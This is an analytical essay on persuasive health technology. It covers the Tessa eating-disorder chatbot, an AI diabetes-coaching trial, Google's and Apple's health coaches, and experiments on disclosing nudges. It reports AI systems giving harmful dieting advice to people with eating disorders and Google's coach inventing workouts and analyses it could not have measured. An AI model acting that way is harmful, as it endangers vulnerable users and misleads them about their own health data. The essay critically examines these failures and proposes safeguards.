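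The researchers found these replies by reading the conversations every month from December 2019 to May 2020. Reading the conversations, which contained 52,129 user comments, took at most 60 hours. By the last few months, they were finding only minor errors. They still recommended regular review of finished chatbots, because any change can cause new faults. They had learned this when a reminder they added for some users broke the unsubscribe function.

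*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial of the scripted version with 700 women at high risk, 352 of whom got Tessa while 348 went on a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by a small margin of 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall eating disorder symptoms also improved more at three months (0.29), but not at six. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

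The most striking result was that the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high with Tessa as on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 80% of the women on the waiting list had remained free of one, for example, almost 90% of the Tessa group would have. But as the psychiatrist Evelyn Attia pointed out in The Hospitalist (2022), comparing a programme with a waiting list shows only whether it is better than nothing.

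The trial also excluded women who already had an eating disorder, but The Hospitalist reported that NEDA would offer Tessa to people who screened positive for one, as well as to people at high risk. Before anyone changed the software, NEDA was therefore planning to use it with people for whom the trial provided no evidence.

### The end of the helpline

Tessa went live on NEDA's website in February 2022. NEDA had also run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Demand had more than doubled during the pandemic. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days.

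On 27 March 2023, the helpline's staff notified NEDA that they had formed a union. Four days later, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs in June. It denied any connection between the union and the layoffs, and cited the waiting times, its legal liability and a three-year review.

In a recording of the call with staff, NEDA's board chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology". But Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) that NEDA had never intended Tessa to replace the helpline. Either way, the chatbot would still be available to people who came to NEDA for help after the human service closed, which was about to happen.

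### The upgrade and the advice

In 2022, Cass added generative AI to its products, including Tessa, so the software could compose new answers to users' questions. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the original team, apparently didn't know either. In May 2023 she was still assuring journalists that Tessa couldn't "go off the rails".

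NEDA had received at least one warning. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the text was soon gone. Rauws said the text came from a script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

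In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa after hearing that the helpline was closing. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon recommended that she lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) describes screenshots in which Tessa also told her to track calories and weigh herself daily.

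When Maxwell published her account, a NEDA vice president called it "a flat out lie", according to Motherboard, and deleted the comment after seeing Maxwell's screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tested Tessa and got similar advice. On 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots, NEDA took Tessa offline.

Cass partly blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick the chatbot during a 600% surge in traffic. It counted about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. Maxwell's opening question was an ordinary one, though other users may well have tried to trick the chatbot. The 0.1% is also a share of all messages, including greetings and course material, so the share of conversations about food or weight that contained harmful advice could have been much higher. Thompson said that 5,200 earlier users had produced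 no complaints, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's complaint.

### Why ordinary diet advice can injure

Doctors generally consider losing a pound or two a week safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. A large American health system had adapted Tess, X2AI's general chatbot, to support weight management in adolescents with prediabetes, according to *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. Tessa's advice would have been far more suitable in that project, though there is no evidence that it came from there.

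For someone with anorexia, eating too little is part of the illness. A calorie limit gives her a number to stay under, which she has a reason to lower each time she weighs herself. Tessa's course was meant to reduce worry about weight, but this advice could increase it. Users also had more reason to trust the advice than a magazine diet, because it came from an eating-disorder charity. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that Tessa's answers presented intentional weight loss as compatible with recovery. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot, and it is not known whether its advice made anyone ill.

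Tessa gave its advice openly and nobody seems to have meant to exploit anyone, so the case doesn't fit the usual picture of manipulation. Asking for consent would have given little protection, since a woman with anorexia might readily agree to a goal of losing weight. The most useful of Jacobs's three conditions here is that persuasive technology must serve the user's interests as well as fit her goals.

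### Jacobs's taxonomy of vulnerability

Jacobs uses a taxonomy by the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds to identify what harm a person is vulnerable to, why they are vulnerable and what safeguard they need. Inherent vulnerability comes from people's bodies and their emotional and social nature. Situational vulnerability comes from their circumstances, and is called pathogenic when something meant to help makes an existing vulnerability worse or creates a new one. The taxonomy also separates vulnerabilities that are already present (occurrent) from potential ones (dispositional).

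In Jacobs's example of the calorie-counting app, the user, Elisa, has exercise bulimia. Her belief that others will accept her only if she meets certain beauty ideals is a situational source of vulnerability, and her susceptibility to the illness is inherent and occurrent. The app could make both worse. Jacobs wrote before the Tessa case, but her taxonomy fits it well:

| Harm | Source of the vulnerability | Safeguard |
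|---|---|---|
| A user with an eating disorder eats even less | Inherent and occurrent: her illness | Screening before use and referral to treatment |
| A user at risk develops a disorder | Inherent and situational, still dispositional: worry about weight, pressure to be thin | A tested course with no weight-loss advice |
| A user can't get help when she needs it | Situational: scarce treatment, a closing helpline | A route to a human |
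| A user diets because an eating-disorder charity's chatbot recommends it | Pathogenic: the chatbot itself | Retesting after changes, review of conversations, a named party answerable for the result |

The first three vulnerabilities existed before Tessa, which created the fourth. Better screening would expose fewer people to the chatbot's advice, but it would not make the advice safer.

Jacobs warns that labelling groups as vulnerable can lead to unjustified paternalism. Barring everyone with an eating disorder from using chatbots would be an example, since many of them wait a long time for treatment. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a scripted chatbot made for people waiting for treatment. The better rule is to offer a chatbot only to the groups it was designed for and tested with.

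### Missing safeguards

Once Cass had added answers that nobody had written in advance, the trial was no longer good evidence of Tessa's safety. A short list of test questions, including "How can I lose weight?", would probably have exposed the problem, since Maxwell found it in one conversation. The contract should have required NEDA's written approval for any such change. NEDA could also have asked Tessa the same questions every month, in case Cass forgot to seek approval.

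Reading conversations would have been practical too. Chan's reviewers each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less. At that rate, one reviewer could have read all 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend in about 10 to 13 hours. Instead, two outsiders, Ostroff and Maxwell, found the problems.

Even careful screening misses some people with eating disorders. The questionnaire that Chan and colleagues used detects about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder. A chatbot for people at risk must therefore also be safe for people who are already ill. According to The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*, some users said the upgraded version of Tessa gave them dieting advice even after they told it they had an eating disorder.

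People who fail the screening also need another source of help. The researchers had given such people details of NEDA's directory of treatment providers and its helpline, but NEDA was now closing the helpline. Tessa's crisis module could refer users to a hotline only if it recognised certain words, and a request for a diet plan is unlikely to contain any of them.

*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) proposed a design method before Tessa's launch that addresses some of these problems. The method starts from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that everyone should have, such as good health and respectful relationships. Designers and the people affected choose the relevant capabilities together. The designers then ask what might prevent some users from benefiting, such as severe illness or difficulty putting feelings into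 words, and turn each capability into norms and then into specific design requirements.

Jacobs applies the method to an imaginary therapy chatbot. Respectful relationships require confidential conversations, which may mean encrypting them so that no one else can read them. But encryption would prevent monitoring by clinicians, which may be needed because health requires professional guidance. Jacobs suggests resolving the conflict with a panic button, an emergency contact or a self-assessment that sends people with severe problems to a professional.

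The self-assessment would have been useful for Tessa, but a panic button works only if the user recognises that something is wrong, and a woman who welcomes dieting advice won't press it. Full encryption would have prevented the researchers from finding the praise for "Don't eat". For this group, it seems better for staff to review conversations with the names removed, provided users know about it. Designers would also have to repeat the whole process after each major update, because a supplier's changes can undo a careful original design.

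It was also unclear who was accountable for Tessa. The researchers had designed it but no longer controlled it, Cass ran it for free, and NEDA said it didn't know what it was offering. Users had come to NEDA and trusted its name, so NEDA should have been accountable to them, whatever complaint it had against Cass. NEDA could at least switch Tessa off, and did so quickly once it believed Maxwell.

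### Laws on mental-health chatbots

In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah became the first American states to pass laws on AI in mental-health care, and several others took up the issue in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?*. Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they may do with personal information, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

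The law applies to chatbots that use generative AI, which the Utah Legislature (2025) defines partly by its "non-scripted outputs". It would not have covered the original Tessa, which was scripted, even though some of the scripts contained harmful praise. It would probably have covered the upgraded version for users in Utah, but its disclosure and privacy rules would not have prevented the dieting advice. Maxwell already knew that she was writing to a chatbot, and keeping her data private would not have made the advice safe.

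A more promising part of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) gives suppliers a legal presumption in their favour, which others can rebut, if they meet its requirements for written chatbot policies. A policy that required retesting after every update could have caught the fault in Tessa. But Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025) only advises companies to "consider" writing and filing a policy, which suggests that doing so is optional.

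Illinois and Nevada are stricter. Quartz (2026) reports that neither state allows AI to practise therapy, and that fines in Nevada reach $15,000 per violation. Whether these laws would have covered Tessa depends on whether a prevention course counts as therapy. Tessa used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, but its makers offered it as prevention. If the course did count as therapy, the laws could have stopped the dieting advice, but they might also have blocked the scripted course that had helped women in the trial.

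California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, and their requirements include protocols for preventing self-harm, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. Tessa already had a crisis module of that kind, but a protocol that looks for talk of suicide would probably miss a woman asking how many calories to cut. The European Union instead prohibits some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

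## Automated health coaches: a diabetes prevention trial and consumer apps

The trial of Tessa compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it couldn't show how software compares with a person. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The trial assigned 368 American adults at risk of diabetes to a fully automated coaching app or to human coaches for a year, and almost the same share of each group met the health goals. Companies also sell automated coaches directly to the public. These may use similar methods, but the companies have to make money from the people they coach.

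### A year with an app or a human coach

People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is above normal but too low for a diagnosis of diabetes. In the United States, doctors can refer them to the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course in changing everyday habits. The course is effective, but few people take part, according to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*. Most digital versions rely on human coaches, which limits how many people they can serve.

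The National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). The trial ran from October 2021 to December 2024 at two clinical sites, in Maryland and Pennsylvania. Patient Care Online reports that the participants' median age was 58 and 71% were women. All had prediabetes and were overweight or obese.

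One group got Bluetooth scales and a phone app that used reinforcement learning, with no human coach. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, a later analysis of the trial, describes an app with personalised recommendations, lessons, self-monitoring tools and notifications that adapted to the user. The other group got a referral to an officially recognised programme with remote human coaches. The programme had 16 weekly sessions and then one every two to four weeks.

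The goals combined weight, exercise and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Participants succeeded if their HbA1c stayed below 6.5%, the usual threshold for diabetes, and they met at least one of three targets: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% and exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. The systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports the results for each goal.

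| Result | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the combined goal at 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people per group) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Median exercise per week at 12 months | 210.5 minutes | 174.4 minutes |

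The researchers tested whether the app's success rate was no worse than the coaches' by more than a margin fixed in advance. The app's rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, and another review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, gives 8.2 points as the one-sided 95% confidence limit on the shortfall. The app passed, so the margin must have been wider than 8.2 points, which is quite generous. If coaches succeed with 32 people in every 100, these results are still compatible with an app that succeeds with only 24. The best estimate is that the two were about equally effective, but a larger trial could still find a difference that matters to patients.

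The trial compared referral to the app with referral to human-led programmes, so its results include people who never started. This helps a doctor decide where to send a patient, but it doesn't show that the app coaches as well as a person does once someone starts. More people started the app, perhaps because they could do so at home without waiting for a session. If the human-led programmes had got as many people to start, and the same proportion of starters had finished, about 57% would have completed them instead of 50%. The difference in starting therefore accounts for roughly half the gap in completion. But the app's higher completion rate didn't lead to more successes, which suggests either that the human coaches achieved slightly more with the people they kept or that completing the programme matters less than hoped.

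The trial also had no untreated group, and some people's HbA1c falls by 0.2 points without any help, especially if doctors selected them because an earlier reading was high. The trial therefore relies on older evidence that the human programme works. About two thirds of each group missed the goal.

### What equal results say about autonomy

A coach could help someone lose 5% of her weight by explaining which changes would make the most difference to her, or by pestering her until she gave in. Two programs could therefore get the same results on weight, blood sugar and exercise while treating participants very differently. In the later analysis, participants also reported how useful they found each feature, which comes closer to their own view of the app. But a participant could find a prompt useful without knowing why the software had sent it that evening.

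The higher completion rate is weak evidence too. People may have found the app more agreeable, or it may only have been less demanding than a weekly appointment. The goals came from public health standards, though people who join a diabetes prevention trial presumably want to avoid diabetes.

The result matters more for the choice clinics offer. If the app and the human coach work about equally well, a patient who dislikes software recording her habits can choose the coach without expecting worse results, and a patient who dreads weekly sessions can choose the app. Nobody could justify pressing either patient to switch by claiming the other method works better. The result could also encourage insurers to pay only for the cheaper method. Average health might stay the same, but patients who wanted a human coach would lose that option.

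### Google's coach for Fitbit

In May 2026, Google replaced the app for its Fitbit trackers with Google Health. Subscribers get a coach that runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Snyder (2026), in *I tried the new Apple Health app*, reports that the app sums up the user's sleep in the morning and might analyse the day's activity or a workout in the evening. The coach writes these summaries, highlights certain points and suggests what to do about them. Users can also ask it health questions or have it draw up a training plan.

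Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, liked the short summaries and found the coach most useful for questions about personal data. Bhatia asked it to compare a month's sleep on days with and without exercise, and its answer showed slightly better sleep on the days without. Bhatia found this interesting and noted that the difference was very small. A less careful user might have concluded that exercise was harming her sleep, when perhaps she only exercised on her busiest days.

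The coach therefore uses records of sleep, workouts and daily activity, and it also remembers what people type. The app itself holds more sensitive material. *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking* (McNeal, 2026) also lists changes to medical records and pregnancy tracking. The coach doesn't necessarily read every record the app stores. Someone deciding whether to add her blood pressure needs to know whether the coach will read it, and a list of the coach's sources with a switch beside each would tell her.

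Complaints began soon after the launch. In June, Blake (2026) reported in *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* that users were calling the coach's fitness advice "unhinged". By August, users were complaining about workouts that had never happened. TechRadar's *‘All of these states are made up’* quotes a Fitbit Inspire owner who had received an analysis of how they moved during exercise, which that tracker can't provide.

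Bhatia complained mainly about the coach's memory. Bhatia once asked whether it was fine to take magnesium and another supplement together before bed, and the coach then asked almost every evening whether Bhatia was keeping up the routine. The coach offered no list of what it remembered and no real way to make it forget. Bhatia became wary of asking it about health at all and took such questions to Gemini, Google's general chatbot.

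Posts on Reddit can't show what share of users had these problems, because satisfied users have little reason to post. Google responded in August with an update that let people hide the coach, according to TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'*. An October update changed the coach's memory and customisation, which may have dealt with Bhatia's complaint. Google released another update in November, and a new fault that month removed skin temperature and heart-rate variability readings from some users' apps. At the end of November, BGR's *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (2026) reported that some users were still unhappy with long messages that were obvious or out of date, while others considered the coach a minor flaw in a good tracker.

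### Apple's health app

Apple (2026) announced its own redesigned Health app on 9 September. Snyder tried an early version and found short summaries backed by charts, with no apparent advice. But in its announcement, Apple promises a "For You" section with recommendations based on the user's habits (quoted in Cipriani, 2026, *Apple’s new Health app returns in the first iOS 27.3 beta*). After several nights of broken sleep, for instance, the app might suggest changing how the user winds down before bed.

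The app also calculates a "Health Age" from measurements such as resting heart rate, sleep and fitness, and compares it with the user's real age. The newest watches add a readiness score from 0 to 10 with one of four verdicts: "Recover", "Pace Yourself", "Ready" or "Go For It".

People with ordinary iPhones can't yet use any of this. *Apple's redesigned Health app returns in iOS 27.3 beta* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that Apple removed the new app from a test version of its software in October without explanation and restored it in the next one. The app was still in a test version for developers on 30 November, according to TecStudio's *Apple libera iOS 27.3 beta 3 para desenvolvedores com app Health redesenhado* (2026). It is therefore too early to compare customers' experience of the two companies' apps.

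### Sax's argument about for-profit apps

Sax (2021), in *Optimization of what?*, argues that a for-profit health app can manipulate people because the company optimises it for use and sales while claiming that it serves their health. Whether an app sells subscriptions, advertising or data, it earns more if more people use it more often. Apple advised developers that "the path to monetization is through engagement". Companies therefore experiment continually to find out what brings each kind of user back and what gets them to pay.

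None of this is enough to count as manipulation, because all commerce would then count too. Sax calls influence manipulative only if it meets four conditions together. It must be intentional. It must serve the influencer's ends while disregarding the target's real interests, or serve those interests only because doing so helps sales. It must work by targeting something exploitable in the person, such as an insecurity about her weight. And the influencer must not disclose what it is doing.

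The second and fourth conditions are easier for health apps to meet, because almost everyone wants to be healthier and an app can present nearly anything as healthy. When Sax examined MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter, a blog filled about 80% of its home screen. One post, on why readers should give up their alarm clocks, was actually an advertisement for sleep coaches and sleep products. Users who like the app may well become healthier, but Sax regards this as a by-product of trying to keep them using it. More time in a calorie counter can harm someone with an eating disorder.

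Sax's evidence about what companies optimise is weaker. The meditation app Headspace looks simple and calm, but in 2018 it advertised for a manager who would be "optimizing conversion and retention" (conversion means turning users into paying customers). Sax concedes that job advertisements suggest such practices without proving them. Almost any subscription company would want to keep its subscribers, and the advertisement doesn't show whether Headspace would do so by exploiting anxious people or by recording better meditations.

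Unlike Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, Sax doesn't require the influence to stay hidden, because people who know the techniques, like Klenk's Zaire, can still be swayed by them. Sax's account is also narrower than Klenk's, because it excludes people who steer others for the benefit of those they steer. If a charity's walking app learned to prompt Ruth on her loneliest evenings, Klenk could call it manipulative but Sax probably could not, because the charity gains nothing from her. Ruth might find the message just as intrusive from either sender.

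One objection is that even a billboard for running shoes could meet the four conditions. Sax accepts that it might, but sees a large difference in degree, because a billboard shows everyone the same message in one place, while an app collects information about each user and can reach her at any hour.

The complaints about Google's coach do not establish that it is manipulative in this sense. A company trying to hook its customers would be unlikely to invent their workouts on purpose. The nightly question about supplements looks more suspicious because it starts a conversation every evening, but a crude memory would produce the same question without anyone intending it. Google offers free and paid versions, and Kellen (2026) reports in *Google Health Premium vs. Free Features* that it added features to both in October. Selling upgrades is therefore part of Google's business, as it is for the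 apps Sax describes. Whether the coach's advice is designed to sell them depends on what Google rewards it for, and outsiders can't work that out from the messages.

### Choosing an app and leaving it

Defenders of these apps can reply that nobody has to use them. Ruth chose her app and can delete it at any time. On this view, commercial pressure protects users, because a company that treats them badly or doesn't help them will soon lose them to a competitor.

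Google's experience partly supports this. Users could see what was wrong and switch to other apps. TechRadar's *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’* reported in September that errors in food tracking were driving many of them to do so. Google let people hide the coach and then revised it, apparently in response to complaints.

But customers can put this pressure on a company only over faults they notice. The owner of the Fitbit Inspire spotted the false analysis because she knew what the tracker could measure. She would have had no way to tell if the app had timed a subscription offer for the evening when its data suggested she was most worried about her health. Sax's charge concerns this kind of influence, which users can't detect.

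Leaving is also harder than deleting an app. Fitbit owners had already bought their trackers when Google replaced the software, so they never chose the new app. Snyder had paid $800 for an Apple Watch a year before Apple announced a readiness score that works only on newer models. Bhatia left the coach but kept using Google, taking the same questions to another of its products.

The diabetes trial gives another reason not to infer much from how many people stay in a programme. Over a third of the people referred to the app didn't complete the programme, and half of those referred to human coaches didn't either, although both programmes had a sound medical purpose. A high dropout rate therefore doesn't show that a programme is manipulative. Manipulative apps may even keep more of their users, because exploiting people's worries can keep them using the app.

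Users' freedom to leave is therefore a good answer to the claim that health apps trap them, but it does little to answer Sax's concern about manipulation. Sax shows how a company could come to manipulate its customers and why it would be tempted to, but he doesn't show that any particular company has done so.

### When the score replaces the feeling

Suppose Ruth wakes up feeling well and plans a long walk, but her watch shows "Recover". She might learn something from this, because the watch has measured her heart all night and a change in heart rhythm can precede noticeable symptoms. She might also stay home because of an inaccurate score. After a year of this, she may check her watch to find out how she feels, which would weaken her capacity for autonomy even if every score were accurate and she had asked for all of them.

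Some people like handing over the judgement. Bhatia has never wanted to spend ten minutes a day on graphs and was glad of summaries that explain what happened and whether it matters. This is a reasonable way to save time, much like asking a knowledgeable friend, though a friend would ask how Bhatia was feeling before giving an opinion.

Errors make the problem worse, and they are harder to notice in a score than in a story. People can reject a story about a run they never took, but they can't check a deep-sleep score against memory. Apple's test version showed Snyder a Health Age immediately, although it needed more data to calculate an accurate one. A user told on her first day that her body is six years older than she is may worry about a figure that changes the following week. Sax cites work by the sociologist Deborah Lupton in which the demands of health apps left people frustrated, guilty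 or afraid of becoming too controlled.

None of this shows that scores displace people's own judgement. *Google Health isn't showing Fitbit users their daily vitals* (Davies, 2026) reports that when the readings went missing from Google's app in November, users looked for other ways to get them. They evidently valued the numbers, but they had bought a tracker to get them and could be annoyed while still being able to judge how they felt. Researchers could learn more by asking half the users of a watch to rate how rested they feel before they see the score and the other half to do so afterwards. If the second group's ratings followed the score much more closely than the first group's, and increasingly so each month, the worry would be well founded.

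The same procedure would work as a safeguard. An app could ask Ruth how she feels, show its score next to her answer and let her see over time which better predicted how her day went. This would take her a few seconds each morning and might show her that she can judge some things better than the app can.

### Assessment by public health systems

Ruth can ignore a gadget she bought herself more easily than an app her doctor recommends. On 26 November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Is Your Doctor an App Now?* with its partners C-HELP and Just Treatment. The study examines how India, Indonesia, Thailand and the United Kingdom assess digital tools that private companies make and public health services use. The tools include symptom trackers, advice chatbots and wearable devices.

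Medical device regulation and health technology assessment already cover some of these tools. The first checks whether a product is safe and performs as its maker intends, and the second checks whether it is worth adopting in a health service. The study concludes that both need to improve to protect patients. Its six recommendations for assessing digital tools more thoroughly cover matters such as who decides, on what evidence, with whose involvement and how decisions stay up to date. Assessors would examine privacy, fairness and ethical implications alongside clinical effect and value for money.

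Privacy International campaigns for stronger privacy protection, so it could be expected to favour more scrutiny, and a review of procedures can't measure how many patients poor tools have harmed. Its point about trust is still persuasive. Patients who trust a clinic tend to trust the app it recommends, as Tessa's users did with a charity. Health services also have their own reasons to favour an app, such as saving money, and these can conflict with patients' interests even when nobody is selling them anything.

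### Safeguards for automated coaches

The diabetes trial is a good example of independent assessment because it was publicly funded and compared the app with the care patients would otherwise receive. But it took more than three years, and Google changed its coach at least three times between August and November 2026. A trial of the August version would give a buyer little information about the one on sale at Christmas. A trial can establish that a type of coach works, but each new version needs retesting, as Tessa's did. Assessors should also ask the company what it optimises, because Sax's argument depends on this and users can't discover it for themselves. Assessment of tools in public health care would not cover coaches that people buy on their own unless regulators extended it.

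Companies could also separate coaching from selling. The coach could never mention products or upgrades, and the company could keep health data from the people who decide when to send offers. Sax proposes a similar duty of care: a company that collects large amounts of data about its users must not target their health-related weaknesses for profit. The company could use the same data to identify people it should not target. A ban on sales messages in the coach would be easier to enforce than this duty, because an inspector can check for adverts, whereas what counts as a weakness is open to dispute. Neither rule would completely remove a company's interest in selling. Apple makes money from watches, and a disappointing Health Age could be a reason to buy one even if the app never suggested it.

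Limits on data would have prevented Bhatia's nightly conversations. The coach could answer a question and then forget the exchange unless the user asked it to remember. This would sometimes make it less helpful, since someone with a nut allergy would rather not mention it before every recipe. A visible list of memories with a delete button deals with most of these cases. The list should include the coach's inferences as well as the user's statements, because an inference like "probably anxious about her heart" is more useful to a salesperson than anything the user typed.

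Letting users set the goal is the easiest of these safeguards to offer and gives the least protection on its own. It stops a coach from pursuing weight loss with someone who only wants to sleep better. But it doesn't restrict the coach's methods, and a company can help Ruth reach her 8,000 steps while using that goal to sell her a subscription. Some goals are also dangerous, like the "Don't eat" that one of Tessa's users entered, so a coach needs limits that the user can't switch off.

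## Experiments on telling people that they are being steered

Writers on persuasive technology propose disclosure more often than any other safeguard. Jacobs wants users to know how an app persuades them, and many of the experts on Tawakkalna wanted an explanation with every prompt. But under the 1999 design principles, designers need not disclose when doing so would significantly undermine an ethical goal. Whether designers ever need this exception depends on how people react when they learn they are being steered. Researchers have tested this mainly with defaults and chatbots.

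"Disclosure" can mean at least four things. Ruth's app could tell her that software wrote the Sunday message, or that its makers want the message to get her out walking. It could explain its technique, such as writing to her on evenings she has spent alone. Or it could tell her whose interest the message serves, such as that of a council that pays for the prompts to reduce traffic. An app can disclose any one of these and hide the rest, so Ruth could see an "AI-generated" label and still not know about the council.

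### Disclosed defaults

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people state what medical care they want if they become too ill to say. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, aged about 50 on average. (The article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.)

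Participants first chose an overall goal, such as comfort or the longest possible life. They then accepted or declined five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, or left the decision to someone else. Some forms had the answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others had those prolonging life. Anyone who disagreed had to tick another box and initial it. Half the participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form and half afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

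| Chose comfort over treatment (average of five treatments) | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Blank second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |
| Blank second form, warned before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still worked after a warning, and suggest that policymakers can be open about nudges with little loss. But the gap fell from 17 points to 10, a loss of more than 40%, though the fall could be partly chance. Among people who were warned, dialysis was the only individual treatment for which the default had a statistically significant effect.

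The warning seems to have affected the two groups differently. About 80% of participants chose comfort as their overall goal, whichever form they received. The warning raised the share choosing comfort by 11 points among those whose form favoured prolonging life, but didn't lower it among those whose form favoured comfort. It may therefore have helped mainly the people whose default went against their goal. This is only suggestive, because someone can want comfort overall and still accept dialysis.

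In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested a nudge that benefits other people, using real money. They gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and asked how much they would give to a fund that buys and retires European carbon permits. One group typed an amount into an empty box. The others saw a button with a default of €8 and had to click "Different amount" to give anything else. Some of them also read that the default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both.

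| Group | Students | Average gift | Gave something |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 | 52% |
| €8 default | 171 | €2.95 | 71% |
| €8 default, told of its influence | 162 | €3.04 | 74% |
| €8 default, told of its purpose | 39 | €2.92 | 72% |
| €8 default, told of both | 41 | €2.85 | 66% |

The default raised the average gift by €1.13, largely because more students gave something. None of the disclosures detectably changed this effect. They also did not make students angrier or more likely to see the default as a threat to their freedom.

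However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the sentence about influence, from a fall of about €0.55 to a rise of about €0.73. The sentence could therefore have removed almost half of the default's effect. Disclosing the purpose could have cancelled nearly all of the default's effect undetected, because the groups that learned it were so small.

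A meta-analysis that Paunov co-wrote helps with this problem by pooling 19 studies. It found that disclosed nudges worked as well as undisclosed ones, but only two of the studies took place in the field, and defaults were over-represented. In some experiments, disclosure even increased compliance. *Transparent by choice* (2022), for example, reports that people complied more with a digital default when whoever set it disclosed it in advance.

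### What participants understood

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews this literature and also finds that disclosure rarely weakens a nudge. One exception is an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, where the share of participants giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they learned about the default. But most of the review explains why the general finding may mean less than it seems to.

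One reason is that many participants don't take the disclosure in. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option unprompted, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out, so the message informed only about another quarter of them. If a default changes the choices of 20 people in every 100, and the message cancels its effect on the quarter of people it newly informs, the effect falls only from 20 to 15, which a small experiment could easily miss.

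Participants who were not told about a nudge may have noticed it anyway. In a study by Dhingra and colleagues, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. When a default is already obvious, comparing it with the same default plus a notice is a weak test of the effect of telling people.

Participants may also want to please the researchers, who usually set the default and often benefit from it. In many of the studies, the default was to answer extra survey questions without pay. One disclosure told participants that going along with the default would guarantee the success of the research, which sounds more like a request than a warning. Unlike an energy company's customers, people who earn money from online studies have good reason to go along with it, since researchers approve their work and payment.

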